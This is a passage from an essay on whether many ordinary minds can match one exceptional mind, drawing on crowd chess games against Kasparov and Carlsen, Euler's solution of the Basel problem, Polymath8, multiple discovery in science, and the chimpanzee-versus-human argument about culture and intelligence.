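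It is harder to tell whether the World played better than its best members. Nielsen thinks it did, and calls the World arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. Another reader replied that the real team was Krush, Khalifman and a few others, and that the thousands of voters mattered only because they followed good advice. The reply seems mostly right about the voters but too dismissive of the forum, which produced at least one of the game's best moves.

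The same reader put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Khalifman. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player can expect about 12% of the points against an opponent rated 350 points higher, and 30% against one rated 150 higher. Krush or Khalifman could easily have lost a single game to Kasparov, so the result alone can't show that the team was better than either of them. The quality of the World's moves is better evidence. But with a day for each move, players can look up openings and try out variations on a board, which narrows the gap between them, so Khalifman alone might also have given Kasparov a difficult game.

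The reader would even have bet on three grandmasters rated around 2500, working together at this pace, to beat Kasparov. If he is right, a few people can make up for a moderate difference in ability. A player facing an opponent rated 800 points higher can expect only 1% of the points. Kasparov was rated much less than 800 points above the World's grandmasters, so the game is little evidence about whether any team could close such a gap.

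The game also shows that the work of choosing a chess move is easier to divide than it looks. The World had to settle on one move, but before the vote different people could examine different replies, and Krush's tree combined their findings. Another former world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996, whose voters had much less help coordinating.

### Later games against the crowd

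In 2025 a crowd held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). They played a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so standard openings helped neither side much. According to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the crowd had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves. It averaged about 16,000 votes per move, or one for every nine people who had joined by the end.

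The crowd nearly lost the game at move five, when 35% of the voters chose a bishop move that would have cost it a piece and the better move won by only 700 votes. After that, the members organised their discussion better and began to watch for moves that might lose the game. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better in the opening but that the crowd then gave him no chances.

According to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, checkmated a team of around 70,000 in 2024. Carlsen drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat a team from his own country, Norway, in 2014. Counting Karpov's and Kasparov's games and the 143,000-person team's draw, crowds lost four of the six games and drew two.

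The 2025 draw is also harder to interpret than Kasparov's win. In 1999, chess programs were useful to both sides but not yet much stronger than the best human players. A program on an ordinary phone now plays much better than Carlsen, so the draw is evidence about human groups only if the voters and analysts didn't consult one.

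## Euler against a company: what exceptional individuals show

The laboratory puzzles took people a few hours at most, and even the chess games lasted only months. A scientific problem can stay open for decades while many able people work on it, so the history of science may be a better place to look for things that only an exceptional mind can do. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did alone. One can argue likewise that a company of average mathematicians would probably have failed to produce the work of the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler (1707–1783). If this is right, there are tasks on which no number of ordinary people can replace one extraordinary person.

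Nobody has run either contest, and neither comparison specifies a time limit, so on their own they are only intuitions. Output doesn't settle the question either. Euler produced about a third of everything published in the mathematical sciences in the last three quarters of the 18th century, according to an estimate quoted in the blog post *Leonhard Euler, John Von Neumann and IQ Part 2* (2020). Even if that is true, other people wrote the remaining two thirds, and a large company can always write more papers. The argument has to rest on particular results that able people tried and failed to get.

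### The Basel problem

The Basel problem is to find the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers. According to *Dances between continuous and discrete* (2019), Pietro Mengoli raised it in 1650, and Gottfried Leibniz and the brothers Jakob and Johann Bernoulli later looked for the answer. Hassler and Hosseinkouchack (2021), in *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes*, write that Jakob, in Basel, admitted defeat and asked anyone who found the sum to tell him. Euler, a former student of Johann's, found the sum in 1735, when he was 28.

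Plus Magazine's *The Basel problem* explains that the series converges very slowly, so adding up the terms hardly helps. After a thousand terms the total is still about 0.001 too small, and each further decimal place takes about ten times as many terms. Euler had an approximation accurate to more than ten decimal places. A million clerks, each adding one term per second day and night, would need about 32 years to get fifteen places by plain addition. A big enough company could do this because the work can be fully divided among the clerks, but they would get only a long decimal, not the exact value.

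Euler had tried several methods without success before he found the answer, "quite unexpectedly", as he put it. The shorter of the two derivations in his paper *On the sums of series of reciprocals* starts from the series for the sine, which mathematicians already knew:

sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

Dividing by x gives:

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

This expression is zero when x is π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. An ordinary polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors of the form 1 − x/r, one for each root r. Euler treated the infinite series as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots. The factors for π and −π multiply to 1 − x²/π², those for 2π and −2π multiply to 1 − x²/4π², and so on:

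sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right side gives an x² term with the coefficient −(1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + …). In the series, the coefficient of x² is −1/6. The two must be equal, and multiplying both by −π² gives:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

The same product gave him the sums for fourth powers, sixth powers and every even power up to the twelfth.

Euler's argument has a gap, which Sandifer (2004) explains in *Basel Problem with Integrals*: two functions can have the same roots and the same value at zero without being the same function. Sandifer's example is sin x / x multiplied by eˣ. If Euler had applied his reasoning to that function, he would have concluded that the sum was −π²/3, which is impossible for a series of positive terms. Euler's product formula is correct, but he had not proved it. In 1741 he wrote a different proof that didn't use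 infinite products and needs only routine additions to meet modern standards.

Euler had good evidence that he was right. He multiplied his decimal value by six, took the square root and got the digits of π. His method also produced a series that Leibniz had already found, 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4. Daniel Bernoulli, Johann's son, had two concerns about the argument but did not doubt the result. According to *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006), Johann said, "Finally my brother's burning desire has been fulfilled."

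### Finding an answer and following it

Once Euler had announced the sum, other people could prove it. Johann Bernoulli printed a proof much like Euler's in his collected works of 1742, but he may have known Euler's method by then. His nephew Nicolaus is a clearer case, because he presented quite a different proof in 1738. As Hassler and Hosseinkouchack explain, he squared Leibniz's series, which gives π²/16, and argued that the reciprocals of the odd squares add up to this plus another π²/16, or π²/8. The even squares contribute a quarter of the full sum, so the odd ones contribute three quarters, and the full sum is π²/6.

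Leibniz had found his series in the 1670s, so the starting point of Nicolaus's proof had been available for about sixty years. That result had made Leibniz and the Bernoullis want to sum other series. The answer was also easy to check, since anyone who knew the sum to five decimal places could have multiplied it by six, taken the square root and got 3.1416. Apparently nobody thought to try this, because nothing about the square numbers suggests a circle.

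The Basel problem is a good example of a result that is hard to find but easy to recognise and follow. A company with one Euler and a thousand average mathematicians would have had no trouble accepting his answer. Without him, the company could at least have checked proposed answers easily, which is when many independent attempts help most.

It is much weaker evidence that such a company would have failed. Few people are known to have worked on the problem, and they were not a team. Suppose that twenty able mathematicians tried and failed. If each had had a 20% chance of success, all twenty would have failed only about 1% of the time, so their chances were probably lower than that. But if each had a 1% chance, all twenty would fail 82% of the time, while a thousand such people working independently would all fail less than once in 20,000 times. So we can't tell from the failure of a few people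 whether a problem needs an Euler or a thousand tries. Average mathematicians might have had a much smaller chance than 1%, or none, and we can't tell which from the historical record.

### Bounded gaps between primes

Mathematicians have since come closer to a contest between an individual and a group. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. Until 2013, nobody had proved the same for any fixed difference. That April, Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had worked alone for years, submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million.

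Zhang built on a method by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım. The method slides a fixed pattern of numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6, along the number line. If infinitely many positions of the pattern contain at least two primes, then infinitely many pairs of primes are no further apart than the pattern is wide. Some patterns are unsuitable, such as 0, 2 and 4, where one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. Specialists knew that the method needed a stronger estimate of how evenly the primes fall into certain sequences, but had not been able to supply one. Zhang proved a version strong enough for patterns of 3.5 million numbers.

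In June 2013 Terence Tao, who had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, started an open online collaboration called Polymath8 to improve the bound. The work divided well among subgroups. Some participants strengthened Zhang's estimate, others worked out how small a pattern the estimate could handle, and others used computers to look for the narrowest patterns of a given size. Each subgroup could directly use the improvements made by the one before it. Within about two months the participants had lowered the bound to 4,680.

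That November James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, reached 600 by weighting the numbers in a different way, which did not need Zhang's estimate. The collaboration then adopted his method and, with his help, reached 246 in 2014.

| Who | Numbers in the pattern | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath8 | 632 | 4,680 |
| Maynard | 105 | 600 |
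| Polymath8, using Maynard's method | 50 | 246 |

The collaboration made the largest numerical improvement, a factor of about 15,000. But Zhang had not tried to make his bound small, and anyone who tidied up his argument could have made much of that improvement. People working alone developed the two new methods. This is some evidence that a group can exploit an idea quickly even if it is not the most likely source of the next one.

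But the case does not show that only one person could have had either idea. Tao found essentially the same method as Maynard at about the same time, and Maynard's work would have established a finite bound in 2013 even if Zhang had never published. Polymath8 also included Tao and Pintz, who are far from average mathematicians, so its success is weak evidence of what its ordinary members could have done without them.

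Working alone also has disadvantages. Andrew Wiles began work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 and kept it secret until 1993. Reviewers then found an error in his proof. A commenter on *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius*, an essay defending the importance of solitary work, notes that Wiles relied on papers others published while he was working and needed Richard Taylor's help to repair the proof. The commenter thinks Wiles would have finished a couple of years sooner if he had been less determined to do it himself.

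### A proof too large for one person

By contrast, about a hundred people together proved the classification of finite simple groups. A finite group is, roughly, a complete set of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, and the simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups. The theorem places every finite simple group in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions. The proof runs to more than ten thousand pages in several hundred articles, mostly from 1955 to 2004.

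No one person produced this result, and probably nobody could have done so in a lifetime. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for dividing the work, and Michael Aschbacher did a disproportionate share of what followed. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with about 1,200 pages. For two decades, hundreds of specialists had accepted a theorem whose proof was incomplete. One drawback of large groups is that they can produce a proof too long for any single member to check.

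A mind that ran a million times faster than a human's could have written the whole proof alone. The classification therefore shows that groups can do things an exceptional human can't, but this limit doesn't apply to every superintelligence.

### How concentrated scientific output is

These cases might not be typical, so it helps to look at scientists in general. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted the publications of 6,891 chemists and 1,325 physicists. The number of people with *n* publications was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². By this rule, about 61% of authors publish once, 15% twice and 7% three times, while a very few publish hundreds of times.

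In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price proposed an even simpler rule, that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 people would write half the papers. This probably exaggerates the concentration. If nobody writes more than a thousand papers, Lotka's formula implies that the top 250 or so people, still only 2.5% of the field, write half.

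If the quality of ideas were distributed like this, large groups would do far better than in Miles's bell-curve model. So the statistics that make exceptional individuals look important also make large populations look powerful, if they can find their best members and listen to them.

But a count of papers doesn't measure ability, because someone who runs a laboratory can put their name to work that others did. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which famous scientists get more credit than others for similar work. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims that one can explain nearly all of the distribution of citations by assuming that people cite whoever others have already cited, with no differences in quality. Small early differences in luck could then grow into large differences in reputation. These effects don't show that talent is equal, but they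 do mean that a skewed distribution of papers or citations doesn't prove a skewed distribution of talent.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) tested how much individual scientists matter by studying the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these collaborators with similar collaborators of leading scientists who were still alive. The first group's output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The deaths probably caused the drop, because they had nothing to do with how the collaborators' careers were going.

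But losing a star did not hold back the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 stars who died early and compared their fields with similar ones whose stars were still alive. After the death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have avoided these fields while the star was alive.

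These studies count against the idea that science depends on a few irreplaceable people. They are weak evidence about Euler, because the stars were roughly the top 5% of their profession, and the 2019 study drew its cases from nearly 13,000 of them. The researchers also couldn't observe the discoveries that the dead scientists would have made, so a field could publish more papers and still miss an idea that only its star would have had.

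### Whether someone else would have found it

Many discoveries have more than one discoverer. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the earlier knowledge a discovery depends on, someone will make it.

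Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, studied 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He thought that even many discoveries with one known discoverer belonged in the same class, since people stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it. He still believed in genius, and described a genius as someone whose work would otherwise take many people. In about 400 papers and addresses by the physicist Lord Kelvin, he found at least 32 discoveries that others had also made. It had taken 30 other scientists to make them, several of them first-rate.

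This is probably the most direct historical evidence on whether a larger number of scientists can replace a more able one. For those 32 discoveries, about thirty scientists together matched Kelvin. The comparison covers only the part of Kelvin's work that others are known to have duplicated, and the thirty were not average physicists, since they included Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré.

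Lists of multiple discoveries also exaggerate how inevitable discovery is, because they leave out what only one person found and what nobody found. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton suggested a model in which each possible discovery has many potential discoverers, each with a small probability of success. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. Merton's ratio of 179 to 51 would fit an average of about 0.85 discoverers per discovery. Two or more people would then make 21% of the possible discoveries, exactly one person would make 36%, and nobody would make the remaining 43% in the period. These percentages are only illustrative, because they rest on a single ratio from an incomplete list. But they show that many discoveries could depend on one person even if hundreds of others were made more than once.

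Relativity gives some support to both sides. Commenters on *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* think that someone else would have come up with it within 10 or 20 years. One notes that Poincaré had submitted a paper in 1905, before he saw Einstein's, and argues that Poincaré's theory would have made the same predictions while keeping the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. This is a good argument about special relativity, but AISafety.info's example is general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. The obvious rival for that theory is the mathematician David Hilbert, who was working on its equations at the same time as Einstein in November 1915, but Hilbert had started from Einstein's ideas after hearing him lecture that summer. His work suggests that others could have finished the theory, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have begun it.

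A second person may also make a discovery whose importance nobody notices. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. Kary Mullis invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, and reportedly presented it to colleagues who failed to see its potential. Two other scientists had described a similar process more than a decade earlier. In both cases other people could follow the work but didn't see why it mattered. Euler had no such trouble, because mathematicians already wanted the answer to the Basel problem.

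### More scientists, but not more Einsteins

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that the world has far more scientists than it used to, but not far more Einsteins. It should have more if exceptional discoveries came from exceptional people and such people were a fixed share of the population. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and produced Newton. There may now be a thousand or more times as many trained composers as in classical Vienna, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. He calculated from four lists of significant advances that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total rate of progress would have stayed about the same.

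He blamed the way science is organised. Researchers in a field have limited attention, so most papers are barely read, and the scientific community can't find and spread its best ideas. If he is right, there may already be plenty of Einsteins, and better organisation would allow enormous progress.

Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, and that a discovery such as general relativity can be made only once. One commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how research on it became harder within a few years. Once the discoverers had the idea, making the sheet, attaching wires and taking measurements was simple enough. Before long, a publishable experiment meant stacking several such layers with extreme precision. The organisational explanation also seemed to imply that science would advance at its present rate if it shrank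 to its size in the 1700s, which he doubted.

In a passage quoted in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, Yudkowsky writes that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with more scientists and that an extra decade seems much more valuable than extra people. One explanation he considers is that progress is partly serial, since each discovery has to wait for earlier ones. Another is that new ideas have to wait for the previous generation to die, which has some support from Azoulay's second study. The essay agrees that time helps more than numbers but argues that the effect is smaller than Yudkowsky claims and mostly the result of problems getting harder.

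Economists have measured the decline more carefully. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip makers measured progress by the same standard throughout, so unfair comparisons of fame can't explain this decline. The decline fits the view that problems get harder, but worse organisation could also have contributed, and we can't separate the two effects using the total number of researchers.

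Each explanation changes what we can learn from Euler's career. If the easy discoveries are gone, part of his apparent advantage came from living in 1735, when one person with a pen could still find a result like π²/6. If poor organisation is the reason that adding scientists brings poor returns, people might be able to correct it. Both explanations are probably partly true. The graphene example makes the first hard to deny, and the neglect of Mendel shows that useful work can go unread for decades even in a much smaller scientific community.

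### Whether the contest is fair

The company in the analogy has several handicaps unrelated to its members' intelligence. A company wants to make a profit, and nobody would have paid it to sum the reciprocals of the squares, so its failure to do so would not show that it was unable to. Supposing that a rich patron pays for results removes this handicap. Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, which some people regard as his most important invention, shows that an organisation can pursue discoveries systematically when it has a reason to. But Edison was not an average inventor, and institutions that want difficult research usually try to recruit the best people instead of a larger number of average ones. This suggests their managers doubt that numbers are a good substitute for ability, though they could be wrong.

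Euler did not really work alone, either. The St Petersburg Academy hired him in 1727 (Inquisitive Bird, *Euler, enlightenment genius*), and he corresponded with mathematicians across Europe. He inherited the Basel problem from Mengoli and the Bernoullis, and the sine series from others. The collective-brain theory attributes innovation to networks of people who share and combine ideas. Its proponents think we habitually give individuals too much credit, and a recent statement of this view in Fortune (2026) calls our belief in individual genius a cultural fixation.

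Euler did depend on other mathematicians, but that doesn't explain why he in particular found the sum. Johann and Daniel Bernoulli belonged to the same network and knew much the same mathematics. If everyone has the same problem, tools and colleagues, and only one person solves it, the difference must come from that person or from luck. Had Euler worked in complete isolation, though, he would have had to rediscover most of what he knew, and the company would probably have won.

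A real company might also have an Euler on its staff, and the contest would then be between two individuals. It makes sense to exclude such a person if the question is whether average people can add up to an Euler, but not if the question is whether humanity could match some opponent, since humanity can use all its best people. If the opponent were more able than every living human, though, nobody humanity could recruit would be its equal.

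Other mathematicians would probably have found Euler's results eventually. Nicolaus Bernoulli's proof started from Leibniz's series, which had been in print for decades, and it is hard to believe that nobody would ever have squared it and noticed the result. On this view, Euler was faster than the company but did nothing it couldn't have done in principle. The same goes for any discovery in history, because humans made them all, so none can have been beyond all humans.

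A group that would eventually solve a problem may still solve it too late. The Basel problem had been open for 85 years when Euler solved it, and a company that took another thirty would have been no use to anyone who needed the answer in 1740. So in practice, one person can sometimes beat every group available at the time. Euler's case makes this plausible when the group is a small community of able people working separately. It doesn't show what a large, well-organised company with a good verifier could have done in the same 85 years, because nobody in the 17th or 18th century assembled one.

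## Chimpanzees, culture and the limits of human understanding

Human history can't supply an example of a discovery beyond all humans, so those who want a task that no number of lesser minds could do usually compare humans with chimpanzees instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. No number of chimpanzees could build a rocket.
2. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains. They are about three times as large but have the same main parts, and the two lineages separated only about six million years ago.
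3. So a modest difference between brains can put a task beyond any number of the less able minds.
4. Nothing suggests that humans have the best possible brains, so another modest difference could put some tasks beyond any number of humans.

Nobody has tested the first step of the argument, but it is hard to doubt. Chimpanzees can invent things together. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group that developed a new technique by combining what different animals had tried, and others then learned it by watching. But such inventions seem to be rare, and they don't build on one another for long. Building a rocket takes thousands of steps, some of which need algebra. A chimpanzee presumably has no chance of doing algebra, in which case a million chimpanzees have none either.

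Yudkowsky uses the comparison mainly to refute an argument by Chollet, who had written that if problem-solving depended on brains, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky asked why the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon. The refutation works because minds can clearly do more than the best members of one species can, but it doesn't show how much more a mind could do than the best humans can.

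Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since we started one about as soon as we had evolved the ability. This was soon only by evolutionary standards, as our species existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built a space rocket. The suggestion puts us near the bottom of the range of intelligence that such a species could have, but it doesn't show how high that range goes.

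Across species, power doesn't rise steadily with intelligence. As Grace points out, elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and don't obviously have more control over their environment. Only humans have built rockets, so there may have been something special about the gap between humans and other animals. The two main objections to the chimpanzee argument are both proposals about what made that gap special.

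### Where Einstein belongs on the scale

*My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, describes a line he draws in his lectures. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point because their brains have the same parts and differ at most in small adjustments.

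His reply to Chollet adds a reason from genetics. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour an ability that appeared so rarely, so any complex machinery in the brain has to be common to nearly everyone. Einstein may have had a better-tuned version of this machinery, but he can't have had an entirely new mental ability.

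The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Hofstadter's view has some merit. Yudkowsky measures how different two brains are in design, and by that measure a mouse is fairly close to Einstein too, since it also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But Yudkowsky's chimpanzee argument depends on small differences in design making enormous differences in ability. If they can, two people with similar brains may still have very different abilities.

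Games give conflicting evidence about how widely human ability varies. The chess program Mac Hack was playing in amateur tournaments in 1967, but it took thirty more years for a computer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. By that measure, the gap between an ordinary player and Kasparov is large. But the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from random play to far beyond any human in three days of playing against itself.

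The chimpanzee argument depends on the line continuing past Einstein, not on Einstein and the village idiot being close together. Hofstadter's remark is compatible with the line continuing. As evidence that it continues a long way, Yudkowsky points out that evolution shaped our brains for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and that we need all our concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. That is good evidence for arithmetic, where cheap calculators beat everyone. Grace notes that other tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and even a far better mind might not predict the weather much further ahead, because the weather is chaotic.

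### Culture as the source of human power

The first objection to the chimpanzee argument is that it attributes to brains what culture has done. Humans had much the same brains for a very long time without building anything like a rocket. What changed was cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and adds to. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. A rocket is a product of techne, and one human without inherited culture couldn't build it either, so the argument compares chimpanzees with a civilisation.

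In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's essay as saying that a scientist's own thinking may matter no more to a breakthrough than a single transistor matters to a chip. Chollet also pointed to children who grow up in the wild and never acquire language or other human behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that the visual part of the brain needs light during childhood to develop properly, but nobody concludes that the light does the seeing. Evolution tends to rely on whatever the environment always provides, which for human children has always included other humans. These cases therefore show that our minds need culture to develop, but not how much of the result comes from it.

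The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. All 129 men died, many of them around King William Island, where ordinary Inuit families had lived for generations, using inherited knowledge of how to hunt seals through the ice, sew warm clothes and build snow houses. Franklin's men were a large, capable and well-equipped group, but they failed to work these things out in more than a year in the ice. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island, learned from the Inuit and did well.

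Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna developed this into the theory of the collective brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) says that an innovation no more needs a particular innovator than a thought needs a particular neuron. According to this theory, most new ideas come from lucky mistakes, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. The number of new ideas a society produces depends on how many people it has and how well they are connected, how accurately they learn from one another, and how much they differ in what they know and do.

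A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how the first two interact. Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread *β*, and occasionally one turns out better than the original. From one generation to the next, the skill of the best person changes on average by

β(ln *N* + 0.58) − α.

If this is positive, skill accumulates, and if it is negative, the group gradually loses skill. If *α* is ten times *β*, the group needs more than about 12,400 people to make progress, and a smaller group will lose skill even if its members are just as clever. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though archaeologists dispute that account.

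In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, as the theory predicts, but Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and only about five and a half times as many kinds. The trend also had exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had more people than Yap but fewer kinds of tool. Ten societies is a small sample, and a large population may be a result of good fishing equipment as well as a cause of it.

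Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn a difficult image-editing task from instructions that earlier participants had left. After ten rounds, those who could learn from five predecessors did much better than those who could learn from only one. But more contact isn't always better. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups to find the best combination of ingredients for a virtual remedy. Groups whose members were partly connected found new combinations more effectively than groups in which everyone could see everything, because they maintained a wider variety of solutions.

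Groups can also improve things that none of their members understand. In another of Derex's experiments, people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. Groups can therefore achieve more than their members understand, at least when small changes help and people can see which ones do. A rocket that has to work the first time doesn't meet this condition, which is again the need for a verifier.

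### Toddlers and apes

If culture explains the difference, humans without much culture should think about the physical world roughly as well as apes do. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007) with children of about two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. They tested 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, according to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*. Some tasks were about space, quantity and causes, such as working out what had made a noise. Others were about learning a solution by watching someone, communicating without words and understanding another's intentions.

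| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but about twice as well on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence, and proposed that we have a special set of social skills that lets us take in what others know.

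There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this striking result. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared human toddlers with apes close to adulthood. A human ten-year-old would have done far better on the physical tasks, partly because of schooling but also because a child's brain is still growing at two and a half. The experimenters were also all human, which probably helped the children on the social tasks.

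The tests may also be too coarse to measure general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like the apes. Ravens have done about as well on a version of the tests. If the tests can't distinguish chimpanzees from baboons or ravens, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers don't show that they are equally good at physics.

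### What culture needs from a single mind

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees given access to human culture can use only a little of it. In the 1940s two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and she learned to say about four words. An ape's throat is poorly suited to speech, but sign language avoids that problem. Washoe, a chimpanzee who was taught to sign from 1966, learned more than a hundred signs but never came close to learning what a school teaches.

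Defenders of the culture view can answer that chimpanzees lack the urge and the skill to imitate, and that their reasoning may be nearly as good as ours. They may be right, but the ability to imitate also depends on the individual brain, so a difference between brains would still explain why no number of chimpanzees can build a rocket. Whether we call this difference intelligence matters little to the chimpanzee argument.

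Henrich's model shows how much such a difference could matter. With *α* at ten times *β*, a group needs 12,400 members for skill to accumulate. If its members lose twice as much in copying, it needs about 270 million, and if they lose three times as much, six trillion. These ratios are invented, but the required group size grows exponentially with the loss whichever ratios are chosen. Only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees are alive. A species that is moderately worse at copying could therefore be unable to build up a culture in any population that could exist, even though each step is possible for it.

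Social life and individual ability may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. Among zoo animals kept in similar conditions, the Sumatran ones were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that natural selection for learning from others also improves the ability to solve problems alone. *Animal and human innovation* reports that Muthukrishna and Henrich go further and say that social learning has driven human inventiveness and IQ. If they are right, culture improved human brains as well as tools, and it makes little sense to credit human achievements to either culture or brains alone.

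The other reply is that someone has to come up with new ideas. *Eureka!* quotes three biologists who compare innovation in culture to mutation in evolution, because without innovation there would be nothing to pass on. Crivello uses this point against Chollet, though he concedes that the century someone is born in accounts for 99% of their control over their surroundings and IQ for less than 1%. He thinks this changes at the frontier of knowledge. Plenty of physicists in 1905 had secure posts, libraries and colleagues, but Einstein developed special relativity while working as a clerk in the Swiss patent office. Crivello writes that a civilisation moves as fast as its fastest member, because one person who gets further opens the way for everyone else.

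This is a fair answer to the comparison with a transistor, because the Bernoullis could not simply replace Euler the way one working transistor can replace another of the same type. It is less convincing as a claim about how often one person is indispensable, since Poincaré had most of special relativity too. Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, accepts that individual intelligence plays a part but thinks we would have learned about evolution from Wallace if Darwin had never been born.

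Crivello's example of a crowd is weaker. In *Twitch Plays Pokémon*, 1.2 million people online took 394 hours to finish a video game that a child can finish alone in about 25. But they were all sending commands to the same character at once, so the example mostly shows how badly a crowd does without organisation.

### Universality

The second objection is that, although brains matter, there is no threshold above the one ours have crossed. The physicist David Deutsch argued this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), building on the point about Turing machines. In his view, if thinking is a kind of computation, people could run any program a superior mind runs, using tools for the extra speed and memory.

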